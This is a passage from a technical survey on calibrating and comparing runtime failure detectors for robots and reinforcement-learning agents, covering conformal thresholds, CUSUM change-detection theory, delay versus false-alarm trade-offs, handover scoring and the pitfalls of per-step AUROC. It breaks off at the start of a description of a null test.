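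The "+1" in step 4 also changes the false alarm probability. With 50 episodes and a 5% target, the rule picks the 49th maximum, which gives a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. An ordinary 95th percentile, taken as the 48th of 50, gives 3/51, or 5.9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures from a graph of the objects in a scene, omits this correction and so describes its error level as approximate. *Foresight* (2026), another robot failure detector, sets $\alpha$ to the value that gives the best average of the true positive and true negative rates, rather than to a target false alarm rate.

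Even a correct guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky set of 19 episodes may contain no high maxima and give a low threshold. The true false alarm rate exceeds 10% if all 19 maxima fall below the 90th percentile of clean maxima, which happens with probability $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%. Ward and colleagues had only seven normal runs for calibration and seven for evaluation, and reshuffled them 32 times. With a false alarm target of 15%, their uncertainty score flagged 12% of normal runs on average, but a detector of jerky motion flagged 35%. The standard deviations across reshuffles were 17 and 36 percentage points, respectively. Ward and colleagues attribute the departures from the target to the small number of runs.

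### The threshold rule of DEXTER+C

The same idea works for a detector that adds up evidence. Nasvytis and colleagues divide held-out clean data into two halves to calibrate DEXTER+C. The first half gives the mean anomaly score $\bar A$. In each episode of the second half they add up the excess scores, $S \leftarrow S + A_t - \bar A$, and record the highest value that the sum reaches. The threshold $\tau$ is the 99th percentile of these maxima, for a target of one false alarm in 100 clean episodes. At test time the detector raises an alarm when

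$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A) > \tau.$$

The test-time sum resets to zero whenever it would turn negative, but the calibration sum in the published algorithm does not. Suppose a clean episode has excess scores of −2, −1, +2 and +1. The calibration sum runs −2, −3, −1, 0, and the recorded maximum is 0. The test-time sum runs 0, 0, 2, 3. With a threshold of 2, this episode would stay below the threshold in calibration but cause a false alarm at test time. The test-time sum is never lower than the calibration sum, so the true false alarm rate may exceed 1%. The paper's results tables don't give the false alarm rate that DEXTER+C achieved. Using the resetting sum in calibration too would remove the problem.

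### Constant and time-varying thresholds

A constant threshold has to be higher than the normal peaks to avoid false alarms. If a robot's score normally rises to 9 while it grasps an object and stays near 2 while it carries it, a constant threshold above 9 will miss a score of 6 during carrying. A threshold that follows the normal pattern over time would catch it. But if the robot succeeds at its second attempt to grasp, the peak of 9 comes after the time-varying threshold has dropped, which causes a false alarm.

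Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared three kinds of threshold on five robot tasks. Their detector, FIPER, combines RND-OE, the score for unfamiliar observations, with action-chunk entropy, which is high when the movements that the policy proposes for one situation are scattered over many options. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are above their thresholds. The thresholds were:

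- *Constant*: a high quantile of the episode maxima, as described above.
- *Band*: the mean score at each time step plus a margin. Half of the calibration runs provide the mean. The margin is a high quantile of the largest deviation from that mean in each of the other runs.
- *Per-step*: a limit computed separately for each time step from the spread of scores at that step.

The constant threshold and the band both bound the per-episode false alarm rate, because each takes a maximum over the whole run. The per-step threshold doesn't, since every step adds its own chance of a false alarm. FIPER's results, averaged over the tasks, were:

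| Threshold | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Normalised detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Per-step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

The per-step threshold detects more failures, and earlier, but flags more than twice as many successful runs. Römer and colleagues consider it better for predicting failures and the other two better for detecting failures already under way. The band flags many more failed runs than the constant threshold, with only slightly more false alarms.

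None of the three meets its target. The results are averages over ten targets from 1% to 10%, so false alarms should have averaged at most 5.5%. Römer and colleagues explain that the bound applies only to runs like the calibration runs, and many test runs had altered objects or starting positions. They also trained RND-OE on the calibration runs, which probably lowered its scores on those runs and so made its threshold too low. On the two real-robot tasks they had ten calibration runs, and with that number the conformal rule gives a finite threshold only at the 10% target.

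They also tried an alarm that needs only one of the two scores. If the guarantee holds, its false alarm rate is at most the sum of the two individual bounds, or 11% on average. The constant thresholds flagged 57% of successful runs and the bands 82%, so the guarantee didn't hold in these tests. Requiring both scores can keep false alarms lower even when neither threshold is valid on its own.

### The surgical-robot study

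*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the 19-episode rule exactly as stated above. Its detector, FoMo-FD, learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image normally changes over a short window, given the commanded movements. The detector's score is high when the observed image is an unlikely result of those movements.

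They tested it on four tasks: picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt (a small tube) on a real surgical robot with synthetic tissue. For each task, they recorded 19 successful runs for calibration and set the threshold to the largest of the 19 runs' maximums, with separate thresholds for a fixed camera and a camera at the robot's wrist. The evaluation used 80 other successful runs and 320 failed ones, covering 20 types of failure. The policy failed on its own in 90 of the failed runs, and the experimenters caused the failure in the other 230, for example by opening the gripper or displacing the tissue.

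Three annotators dated the onset of each failure in each camera view, and Huang and colleagues averaged their times. The failures that they caused in simulation kept their original onset labels. They then counted as follows:

| Run | When the alarm occurs | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | At or after onset | Detection |
| Failed | Only before onset | Missed failure; the early alarm goes into a separate count |
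| Failed | Never | Missed failure |
| Successful | At any time | False alarm |

An early alarm in a failed run is therefore neither a detection nor a false alarm. This is stricter than Agia's rule, which would count it as a detection. But the false alarm rate is computed from only the 80 successful runs and excludes the time before onset in the 320 failed ones. If the detector interrupted a surgeon five seconds before anything went wrong, the surgeon would probably call that a false alarm.

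With the wrist camera and the constant threshold, FoMo-FD detected 306 of the 320 failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms in two of the 80 successful runs (2.5%). Huang and colleagues also tried time-varying bands:

| Detector | Constant: failures detected | Constant: false alarms | Band: failures detected | Band: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% | 87.5% | 0.0% |
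| FoMo-FD, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 5.0% |
| FoMo-FD without commanded actions, wrist camera | 83.4% | 3.8% | 80.9% | 3.8% |
| logpZO (unfamiliar observations), wrist camera | 61.9% | 2.5% | 65.3% | 1.2% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 29.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 17.5% |

The band improves logpZO on both measures and makes action-chunk entropy worse on both, so neither kind of threshold is better in general. A vision-language model that classified the wrist video directly, without a calibrated threshold, flagged 17.8% of failed runs and 16.2% of successful ones, so its flags were nearly useless for telling them apart.

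FoMo-FD's false alarm rate of 2.5% is below the 5% target, but it is based on only two false alarms in 80 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 8.7% (95% Wilson interval). Both false alarms came from the ring task, where they occurred in 10% of the successful runs. When Huang and colleagues trained the model four times from different random starts, the wrist camera's false alarm rate averaged 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and its detection rate averaged 93.4%. The detection result is therefore much more reliable than the false alarm result.

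The detection rate also depends on the type of failure. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD detected 98.7% of the failures that the experimenters caused but 87.8% of those that arose naturally. The natural failures are probably the better guide to performance in service. In a replay of the 306 detected failures, which leaves out the 14 missed ones, the mean delay from onset was 0.98 seconds, including computing time. It ranged from 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the lens to 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar place.

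The 5% bound applies to each camera separately. If an alarm from either camera stops the robot, the bound rises to 10%. In the tests, the two cameras together detected 96.2% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs, so the second camera added few false alarms.

### What drift does to the guarantee

A conformal threshold limits false alarms only in episodes that are exchangeable with the calibration episodes. Ward and colleagues note that changes in the surroundings, different operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift break this condition in service. Suppose the threshold is 10 and half of all clean episodes have a maximum score above 7. If wear raises every score by 3, the per-episode false alarm rate goes from about 5% to 50%, and this change can't be detected from the calibration data. Drift that lowers the scores keeps false alarms rare but makes the detector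 miss more faults, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

How much the false alarm rate rises in unfamiliar conditions depends on what the score measures. Agia calibrated several detectors on 50 successful simulated runs of a robot closing boxes, with a target false alarm rate of 5%. One detector measured how far the policy's internal encoding of the scene was from the encodings in the calibration runs. It flagged 2% of successful runs with familiar boxes and 100% of successful runs with boxes of other sizes. Another, STAC, measured how much the policy's successive plans disagreed with each other, and it flagged 6% of successful runs with familiar boxes and 7% with boxes of other sizes. The alarms on boxes of other sizes count as false because the runs succeeded, but they would be correct if the detectors were meant to report novelty rather than failure.

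*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), on monitoring robots that follow instructions, uses a time-varying threshold whose guarantee depends on the same exchangeability condition. The guarantee doesn't apply to the test tasks that have no calibration runs.

Ward and colleagues suggest adaptive calibration or refitting the threshold during long deployments. Using recent runs would adjust the threshold for harmless wear. But if those runs include the early stages of a slow fault, they would raise the threshold and hide the fault, unless someone first checks that the runs were normal.

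## How can detectors be compared on delay and false alarms together?

Raising a detector's threshold makes false alarms rarer and delays longer. Any detector can therefore improve one by worsening the other, so a fair comparison has to hold one fixed or assign a weight to each. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s under the name *quickest change detection*. They can estimate the shortest delay any detector can achieve at a given false alarm rate, but their theory assumes much simpler data than an agent produces.

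### Page's cumulative sum

In the textbook problem, the readings $X_1, X_2, \dots$ are independent. They follow one known probability density, $f_0$, before the onset and another, $f_1$, from the onset on. The log-likelihood ratio of a reading,

$$\ell_t = \log \frac{f_1(X_t)}{f_0(X_t)},$$

is positive when the reading is more probable after the change than before it. CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954 for quality control, adds up these ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

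$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell_t), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The alarm goes off when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$.

Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 1 and their mean shifts from 0 to 1, so $\ell_t = X_t - \tfrac12$. Three clean readings of 0.3, −0.8 and 0.9, followed by shifted readings of 1.4, 0.7 and 2.1, give sums of 0, 0, 0.4, 1.3, 1.5 and 3.1. With $b = 3$, the alarm comes at the third shifted reading, a delay of two steps. The second shifted reading raised the sum even though it was lower than the last clean one.

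After the change, the sum rises on average by

$$K = \mathbb{E}_{f_1}[\ell_t]$$

per step. This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of $f_1$ from $f_0$, and it measures how much evidence of the change one reading supplies. For the shift of one standard deviation, $K = 0.5$. In clean data $\ell_t$ averages −0.5, so the sum keeps returning to zero.

### Three criteria for the shortest delay

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, point out that Page wanted a simple scheme that performed well and did not derive it from an optimality criterion. Such criteria came later, and in all of them $\tau$ is the step of the first alarm, when monitoring stops. An early alarm therefore ends the run, unlike in the benchmarks.

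In 1963 Shiryaev treated the onset $\Gamma$ as random, with the same probability $\rho$ of a change at every step. He minimised the average delay subject to a limit on the probability of an alarm before onset. This amounts to minimising a cost,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tau - \Gamma)^+\big] + \lambda \Pr(\tau < \Gamma),$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is the number of steps of delay that the operator considers as bad as one false alarm. The best rule, as Karunamuni and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, summarise it, is to raise the alarm once the probability that the change has already happened, given the readings so far, exceeds a fixed level.

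Few operators know how often faults arise. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, therefore took the onset as unknown and prepared for the worst. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes this as the first theory of its kind. Lorden limited false alarms through the average run length, $\mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau] \ge \gamma$, where the subscript means that no change ever happens. (This count includes the step of the alarm itself.) Under that limit he minimised

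$$\sup_n \; \operatorname{ess\,sup}\; \mathbb{E}_n\big[(\tau - n)^+ \mid X_1, \dots, X_{n-1}\big],$$

the average delay for the worst onset $n$ and the worst possible readings before it. Pollak proposed a less pessimistic version in 1985:

$$\sup_n \; \mathbb{E}_n\big[\tau - n \mid \tau \ge n\big].$$

This still takes the worst onset, but it averages over the earlier readings, provided that they set off no alarm.

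For CUSUM, the two criteria give the same number. The worst time for a change is when the sum is at zero, because any higher value is already closer to the alarm threshold. A simulation that starts at zero with the change already present therefore measures both. This shortcut isn't available for most learned detectors, and a benchmark that always puts the onset at step 166 measures the average delay only for that onset.

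Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches the shortest possible worst-case delay as the minimum permitted run length grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion. It is optimal under Pollak's criterion only in the limit. The minimum run length also rules out a detector whose alarm is always on, since its run length is 1 even though its delay is 0.

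### Why the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length

For long run lengths, the shortest delay is approximately

$$\frac{\log \gamma}{K},$$

which *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives as CUSUM's delay under both Lorden's and Pollak's criteria. An informal argument has two halves.

The upper half concerns CUSUM. In clean data, the likelihood ratio of any stretch of readings averages 1, so the chance that it ever reaches $e^b$ from a given starting step is at most $e^{-b}$. A new stretch can start at every step, so false alarms occur about once every $e^b$ steps, or less often. Setting $b = \log \gamma$ is therefore enough for a run length of $\gamma$. After the change, the sum rises by $K$ per step and takes about $b/K$ steps to reach the threshold.

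No other detector can do much better. A detector that reacts to $m$ steps of changed data must also react when clean data happen to look the same, which happens over $m$ clean steps with probability about $e^{-mK}$. False alarms would then occur roughly every $e^{mK}$ steps. For that interval to be at least $\gamma$, $m$ must be at least $\log\gamma / K$.

With $K = 0.5$, the formula gives a delay of 13.8 steps at a run length of 1,000 and 23.0 at 100,000, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only about nine steps. The formula is accurate about this increase but overestimates the delay itself by about four steps. With the usual correction for how far the sum overshoots its threshold, CUSUM's mean delay is about 9.5 steps at the shorter run length and 18.6 at the longer.

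In simulations of Shiryaev's rule, the delay grows at the rate theory predicts. Veeravalli and Banerjee used the same shift, with a 1% chance of a change at each step. Lowering the probability of a false alarm from 0.000559 to 0.0000056 raised the mean delay from 18.6 to 27.6 steps, or 4.5 steps for each tenfold reduction. The theoretical value is $\ln 10 / (0.5 + 0.01)$, also 4.5. The 0.01 is added because the chance of a change at each step also counts as evidence.

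Small changes take far longer to detect, because $K$ falls with the square of the shift. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's opening example, the mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, so $K$ is 0.005. The optimal rule raises its alarm about 500 steps after the change, which is as long as a whole LunarLander episode.

### What fails when the data come from an agent

An agent's scores depend on one another. If a score changes only every 20 steps, 1,000 steps contain only 50 fresh readings. For the shift of one standard deviation, the estimate becomes $\log 50 / 0.5$, or 7.8 fresh readings, which take 156 steps, compared with 14 for independent scores. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe an extension by Lai in which the bound still holds, with $K$ replaced by the long-run evidence per step, and a generalised CUSUM approaches it. But the extension requires the probability of each reading given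 all the earlier ones, both with and without the fault. For an agent, calculating these probabilities requires an accurate model of the environment, the policy and the fault.

Nobody has such a model of a fault that has not happened yet, and CUSUM can fail badly if the designer guesses wrong. If the designer assumes a shift of one standard deviation, the sum rises after the change by an average of the true shift minus ½ per step. If the true shift is only half a standard deviation, the sum doesn't rise on average, although a CUSUM designed for that shift would catch it in about 30 steps at a run length of 1,000. The clean distribution can be uncertain too. For that case, Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, reverses the usual problem by fixing the delay for one particular change and minimising the frequency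 of false alarms. This would suit a designer who knows how many steps pass between a fault and a crash.

Novelty detectors get by without a model of the fault by adding up anomaly scores in place of log-likelihood ratios. Nasvytis and colleagues justify the summing rule of DEXTER+C by the optimality of sequential tests, but the optimality proofs cover likelihood ratios only. The difference matters in practice. DEXTER+C subtracts the clean average from each score, so in clean data the excess averages zero and nothing pulls the sum back down. With independent scores of standard deviation 1, a sum without that pull reaches a height $h$ after about $h^2$ clean steps, whereas Page's sum needs about $e^h$. To get the same run length, the designer has to set a much higher threshold:

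| Average run length | Delay of Page's CUSUM | Delay when the sum subtracts only the clean average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 9.5 steps | about 30 steps |
| 100,000 steps | 18.6 steps | about 315 steps |

Both delays are for the shift of one standard deviation. Subtracting slightly more than the clean average would restore the downward pull, but the detector would then miss shifts smaller than the extra amount.

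The theory describes very long run lengths, which are hard to estimate from short episodes. Twenty clean episodes of 500 steps, for example, are too few to distinguish a run length of 100,000 from one of a million. The mean delay is also a poor target when the episode ends in a crash. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) warns that quickest-detection criteria may be inappropriate when an alarm outside a limited window is as bad as a miss.

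*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) replaces the mean delay with the probability of an alarm inside a window after onset, given that none came before onset. It keeps the limit on average run length, and its criterion has Pollak and Lorden versions. Suppose one detector always takes 20 steps to raise an alarm, and another takes 5 steps in 80% of episodes and 80 steps in the rest. Both have a mean delay of 20 steps. If the monitored machine crashes 10 steps after onset, the first detector is never in time, while the second is in time in 80% of episodes. If the machine crashes 25 steps after onset, the first detector is always in time, while the second is still in time in 80% of episodes.

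### Curves of delay against false alarms

The same method of comparison works for agents, although the optimality proofs don't carry over. An experimenter can vary a detector's threshold and plot the mean delay against the false alarm rate at each value. If the false alarm axis is logarithmic, an optimal detector's curve is nearly straight where false alarms are rare. There, the mean delay falls by about $1/K$ steps for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the false alarm rate. In 1999, Fawcett and Provost proposed a related curve for activity monitoring, their term for tasks such as watching phone accounts for fraud. Its vertical axis shows how timely the alarms are, on a scale the user defines for the task.

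A single point on the curve can hide most of the difference between two detectors. The simplest alarm rule compares each reading with a threshold and ignores the past. For the shift of one standard deviation, it compares with CUSUM as follows:

| Average run length | One reading at a time | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 2.9 steps | 2.4 steps |
| 1,000 steps | 54 steps | 9.5 steps |
| 100,000 steps | about 1,800 steps | 18.6 steps |

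In the top row, the simple rule raises a false alarm on 5% of clean steps, the rate that the ACTI study uses. Memory hardly helps there, but it makes detection almost six times as fast at one false alarm in 1,000 steps. An experimenter who looked only at the top row would miss this benefit.

If a full curve is impractical, the alternative is to compare delays at an equal false alarm budget:

1. Choose the budget in the unit that matters in service, for example an alarm in at most 5% of clean episodes.
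2. Set every detector's threshold to that budget on the same held-back clean episodes.
3. Measure the rate that each detector achieves on other clean episodes.
4. Compare the delays and miss rates fault by fault, and repeat for a stricter budget.

The result can depend on the unit chosen in step 1. At the middle severity in the ACTI study, ACTI's mean delay is 2.2 steps without smoothing and 6.2 steps when it averages over 20 steps, with both thresholds set at the 95th percentile of clean scores. But smoothing groups false alarms into fewer episodes. If false alarms were budgeted per episode, the unsmoothed version's threshold would probably have to rise more, and its advantage in delay might disappear.

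### How soon would an alarm come by chance?

A detector that raises alarms at random will eventually raise one after the onset. If the alarm is on at each step with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, the mean delay is

$$\sum_{d=0}^{\infty} d\,p\,(1-p)^d = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At $p$ = 5%, the mean delay is 19 steps, and half of the alarms come within 13 steps. The detector uses no information about the agent, but it almost never misses a fault in a 500-step episode.

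The table shows the delays that Mittag and colleagues report in the ACTI study, averaged over all environments and severities. A miss counts as a delay equal to the number of steps left in the episode. The last row adds the random detector.

| Detector | Clean steps with the alarm on | FPR at 95% TPR | Mean delay in steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 5.0% | 0.128 | 11.1 (8.8–14.1) |
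| Forward reconstruction error | 5.0% | 0.240 | 11.8 (10.9–12.8) |
| PEDM | 4.9% | 0.220 | 12.5 (11.0–14.6) |
| ACTI+O | 5.0% | 0.130 | 15.9 (11.6–21.3) |
| STI | 5.0% | 0.150 | 17.5 (12.4–24.7) |
| Ensemble disagreement | 4.9% | 0.345 | 27.1 (20.9–35.7) |
| Autoencoder | 4.9% | 0.329 | 30.7 (25.3–38.2) |
| Time-series features | 4.9% | 0.221 | 38.9 (29.7–50.9) |
| DEXTER | 4.9% | 0.206 | 46.4 (35.5–60.0) |
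| KDE density | 4.7% | 0.608 | 47.2 (42.6–51.9) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5.1% | 0.385 | 53.1 (37.5–73.9) |
| Occupancy-only | 5.0% | 0.350 | 59.9 (45.6–79.8) |
| DEXTER+C | 4.2% | 0.285 | 131.8 (114.9–152.5) |
| CUSUM | 5.1% | 0.505 | 182.5 (166.2–202.6) |
| Lyapunov divergence | 5.0% | 0.829 | 225.3 (206.6–241.5) |
| *Independent random alarms* | 5.0% | 0.95 | 19 |

Only five of the fifteen detectors have a shorter mean delay than random alarms at the same per-step rate. Mittag and colleagues don't make this comparison; it is inferred from their table and the formula above. It shows that a delay of 15 or 20 steps is unimpressive in itself when the alarm is on for 5% of clean steps. The other ten detectors are not necessarily worse than chance, because their false alarms are not independent.

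Clustered alarms leave long quiet stretches, and an onset is likely to fall in one of them. Suppose again that a score lasts for a block of steps and then jumps to a fresh value, with a 5% chance of an alarm in each block. If 334 steps remain after the onset and the fault has no effect on the score, the delays are:

| How long a score lasts | Mean chance delay | Episodes with no alarm |
|---|---|---|
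| 1 step | 19 steps | 0% |
| 20 steps | 213 steps | 40% |
| The whole episode | 317 steps | 95% |

Every row has a per-step false alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a delay of 53.1 steps, the delay for Mahalanobis distance, is poor if a detector's alarms are scattered but good if they come in blocks of 20.

A better baseline is the detector's waiting time on the clean twin, the number of steps from $t^*$ to the first alarm at or after $t^*$ in the episode without a fault. The twin has the same clustering of false alarms and the same tendency for scores to rise late in the episode. If a detector alarms within 10 steps of the onset in 60% of perturbed episodes and its false alarms are independent, 43% of the twins would also have an alarm by then, so the fault would account for only 17 percentage points. If the false alarms came in blocks of 20 steps, only 7% of the twins would have an alarm by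 then, and the fault would account for 53 points. Mittag and colleagues already run clean twins to compute their matched-time AUROC, so adding the twins' waiting times to the table would need no new simulations.

DEXTER+C needs separate treatment because its threshold, set from episode maxima, limits the share of episodes with a false alarm, which is stricter than limiting the share of steps. Its clean alarm rate of 4.2% is still similar to the others. A detector with a 5% per-step rate and blocks of 20 steps would raise a false alarm in about 72% of clean 500-step episodes. DEXTER+C presumably does so in far fewer episodes, but with the alarm staying on for much of each one. Its delay of 131.8 steps and DEXTER's 46.4 were therefore measured under different false-alarm limits.

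The same difference may help explain why the two studies disagree about DEXTER+C. Nasvytis and colleagues report that it greatly reduces the number of steps to detection, whereas in the ACTI study it takes almost three times as long as DEXTER. Episode length may also contribute, because a sum with no downward drift climbs higher in a clean episode of 1,000 steps than in one of 200, which raises the threshold.

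Among detectors with the same threshold rule, the paired comparisons are more informative than the ranking. ACTI's lead of 1.4 steps over PEDM is within the margin of error. ACTI-Forward, the control without the reverse model, is 2.2 steps faster than ACTI, a significant difference. Judging each score against its normal value at that time step, instead of over the whole episode, produced a larger gain, shortening ACTI's delay by 16.4 steps at the middle severity.

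### Putting a price on both errors

Two detectors on different parts of the trade-off can still be compared if an operator knows what the errors cost. For an agent that can stop or ask for help, let $c_F$ be the cost of a false alarm, $c_D$ the cost of a step of delay and $\pi$ the share of episodes with a change. With $F$ false alarms per episode and a mean delay of $\bar D$, the expected cost of an episode is

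$$C = c_F F + \pi\, c_D \bar D.$$

Suppose each false alarm has a penalty of 10, each step of delay has a penalty of $c_D$, and 10% of episodes contain a change. A sensitive detector with 0.30 false alarms per episode and a delay of 5 steps has an average penalty of $3 + 0.5\,c_D$ per episode. A conservative detector with 0.02 false alarms per episode and a delay of 40 steps has an average penalty of $0.2 + 4\,c_D$. The two penalties are equal at $c_D = 0.8$. The conservative detector is better below that value, and the sensitive one is better above it.

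The share of episodes with a change matters as much as the weights given to delay and false alarms. If only 1% of episodes contain a change, the break-even weight rises tenfold, to 8 per step. If every episode contains one, as in a test set made only of perturbed runs, it falls to 0.08. A threshold tuned to minimise the weighted total on such a test set would therefore raise far too many false alarms in service.

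Each step of delay doesn't always add the same loss. A robot that drifts slowly off its path may lose a little with each step, but if it falls, the loss comes all at once. Suppose the agent crashes 30 steps after the onset unless an alarm stops it, the nervous detector's delay is always 5 steps and the calm one's is always 40, and delay causes no other loss. The nervous detector then loses 3 per episode and the calm one loses 0.2 plus a tenth of the loss from a crash, so the nervous detector has the lower loss whenever a crash loses more than 28. Shortening the calm detector's delay from 40 steps to 31 wouldn't reduce its loss, because the alarm would still come after the crash.

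The harm from a false alarm and the benefit of a correct one both depend on the response. After a false alarm, stopping a machine may waste the whole episode, whereas asking for help may take a minute of somebody's time. A correct early alarm helps little if the backup controller can't handle the fault either, and it does harm if the agent would have coped on its own.

### Scoring the return after a handover

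Experimenters can avoid guessing how to weigh delay against false alarms by letting the alarm take effect and measuring what the agent achieves. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark called YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"). A *novice* policy has mastered its training tasks and now faces unfamiliar ones, such as larger mazes or harder game levels, which an *expert* policy can handle. At each step a coordination rule decides which policy controls the agent, so control can return to the novice after the expert has taken over. The rule's designer has no access to the expert or the test tasks during training.

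The score is the reward minus a charge for each step under the expert's control:

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar R \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{expert in control at } t\}.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for using the expert's help. At $\alpha = 1$, leaving everything to the expert gives a return of about zero. Because users differ in how large a penalty they would accept, Danesh and colleagues measure the return at six values of $\alpha$ from 1/6 to 1 and use the area under the curve of return against $\alpha$.

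This score rewards calling the expert only when the novice would fail, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the expert earns 1 at every step, the novice earns 1 at 40% of steps and 0 at the rest, and no step affects the next. Averaged over penalties from 0 to 1 for each call to the expert, always using the novice scores 0.40, always using the expert scores 0.50, and tossing a coin at each step scores 0.45. Calling the expert only at the steps where the novice would fail scores 0.70. A detector that correctly recognised every task as unfamiliar, and therefore called the expert at every step, would score only 0.50.

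Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid worlds, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. Their novelty detector was Deep SVDD, a network that maps normal inputs into a small sphere and flags any input that lands far from the sphere's centre. The simpler *logit-based* methods call the expert when the novice's action probabilities indicate low confidence.

No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Calling the expert at random, with a probability tuned beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Logit-based methods did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10.

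The count of wins probably overstates how inconsistent the methods are, because seven of the 23 are Deep SVDD with different combinations of inputs, and these similar methods split the wins among themselves. The result for random calls is harder to dismiss. Like the chance delay, it provides a baseline, since a rule that ignores the situation still gets the expert's help some of the time and a detector has to do better than that. The results are also weak evidence about newer novelty detectors, because Deep SVDD dates from 2018 and scores each input without using the rest of the sequence.

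Part of the shortfall comes from how the rules use their scores. Danesh and colleagues trained a reference rule directly on the test tasks with the expert present, which no real designer could do. Rules trained this way performed substantially better than the candidate rules in 10 environments, but choosing among the original candidates with perfect knowledge of their test performance helped little in most environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that comparing one score with a threshold is too simple a way to decide who should be in control.

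When detectors are scored by return, their ranking depends on the expert and on the penalty for asking for help. YRC-Bench keeps this penalty constant within an episode, although a human expert's time may be more valuable at some moments. The benchmark also has no onset, because the test task is unfamiliar from the first step, so its scores can't distinguish a late call for help from an unnecessary one. Injecting a fault at a known step and handing control to the expert at the first alarm would measure both delay and return in the same run.

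## What does AUROC computed per step measure?

Comparing detectors on delay and false alarms requires a threshold, and combining the two into one total also requires a weight for each. AUROC requires neither, which is partly why it is the usual score for novelty detectors in reinforcement learning. Researchers mostly compute it per step, treating each time step of a test episode as one item. In the most common version, *within-episode AUROC*, the steps before onset are the clean items and the steps after it are the anomalous ones.

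### The practice from 2021 to 2025

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) presented the detector RIQN and an early benchmark for detectors that monitor an agent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEDM and tests in which the agent's actions or the physics change. Nasvytis and colleagues criticize both papers for relying mainly on AUROC over single transitions.

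Nasvytis and colleagues also report that measure, and say their test procedure follows the two papers. If the change begins when the agent is in state $s_{t^*}$, every transition up to and including $(s_{t^*-1}, s_{t^*})$ is a negative, and every later transition is a positive.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues continued the practice in *DEEDEE* (October 2025). Their detector uses only the mean of the last ten observations and the similarity of the latest one to the others. They label transitions before the anomaly in-distribution and those after it out-of-distribution, test on 100 episodes, and report AUROC as their only measure of detection. They describe an average gain of about 5% in "accuracy" over strong baselines. In their tests with correlated sensor noise, this is a difference in AUROC, 0.855 for DEEDEE and 0.806 for DEXTER. AUROC is computed without choosing a threshold, so there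 are no decisions to count and the gain doesn't mean that DEEDEE makes 5% fewer wrong ones. They also write that DEEDEE beats PEDM in all twelve of these tests, but in their table PEDM scores 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82 in one of the strong-noise tests on Reacher, a simulated arm.

AUROC also ignores the order of the steps after onset. Suppose 334 steps follow the onset, and a detector's scores have the same distribution as clean scores for the first 34 steps, then rise above every clean score. Its AUROC is (300 + 34 × 0.5)/334, or 0.949. A detector whose scores rise above every clean score immediately and return to the clean distribution for the last 34 steps has the same AUROC. If the agent crashes 30 steps after the onset, only the second detector could have helped. In a similar case from Nasvytis and colleagues' results, PEDM has an AUROC of 0.95 on Reacher with a severe distortion of the agent's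 actions, but its CUSUM version takes 196.6 steps on average to raise an alarm, close to the maximum of about 200.

Scoring single transitions can also miss a change that shows only over several steps. In Nasvytis and colleagues' new tests, noise is present at the same strength throughout the episode, and only its correlation over time changes at the onset. A single noisy transition contains little evidence of this change, and PEDM, which scores each transition separately, averages an AUROC of only 0.59 when the noise affects the sensors.

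### How drift can look like detection

If a detector's score rises at every step of an episode, whatever happens to the agent, then every step after the onset scores higher than every step before it. The within-episode AUROC is therefore 1 even if there is no fault.

Real scores are noisier, but a modest rise is enough to push AUROC above the chance level of 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the average score rises by 1 over the episode, an onset a third of the way through gives an AUROC of about 0.64 with no fault present. A rise of 2 gives about 0.75.

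Such drift is common because episodes have phases. Mittag and colleagues explain in the ACTI study that the errors of learned models typically rise later in an episode, particularly near its end or when the agent touches something. A model of the lander's motion might predict free descent well but touchdown badly, so its error would jump at every landing, including perfect ones.

### The null test

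To measure the effect of drift, an experimenter can score clean episodes as if they contained a fault. This is the *null test*:

1. Run the policy in clean episodes and compute the anomaly scores.
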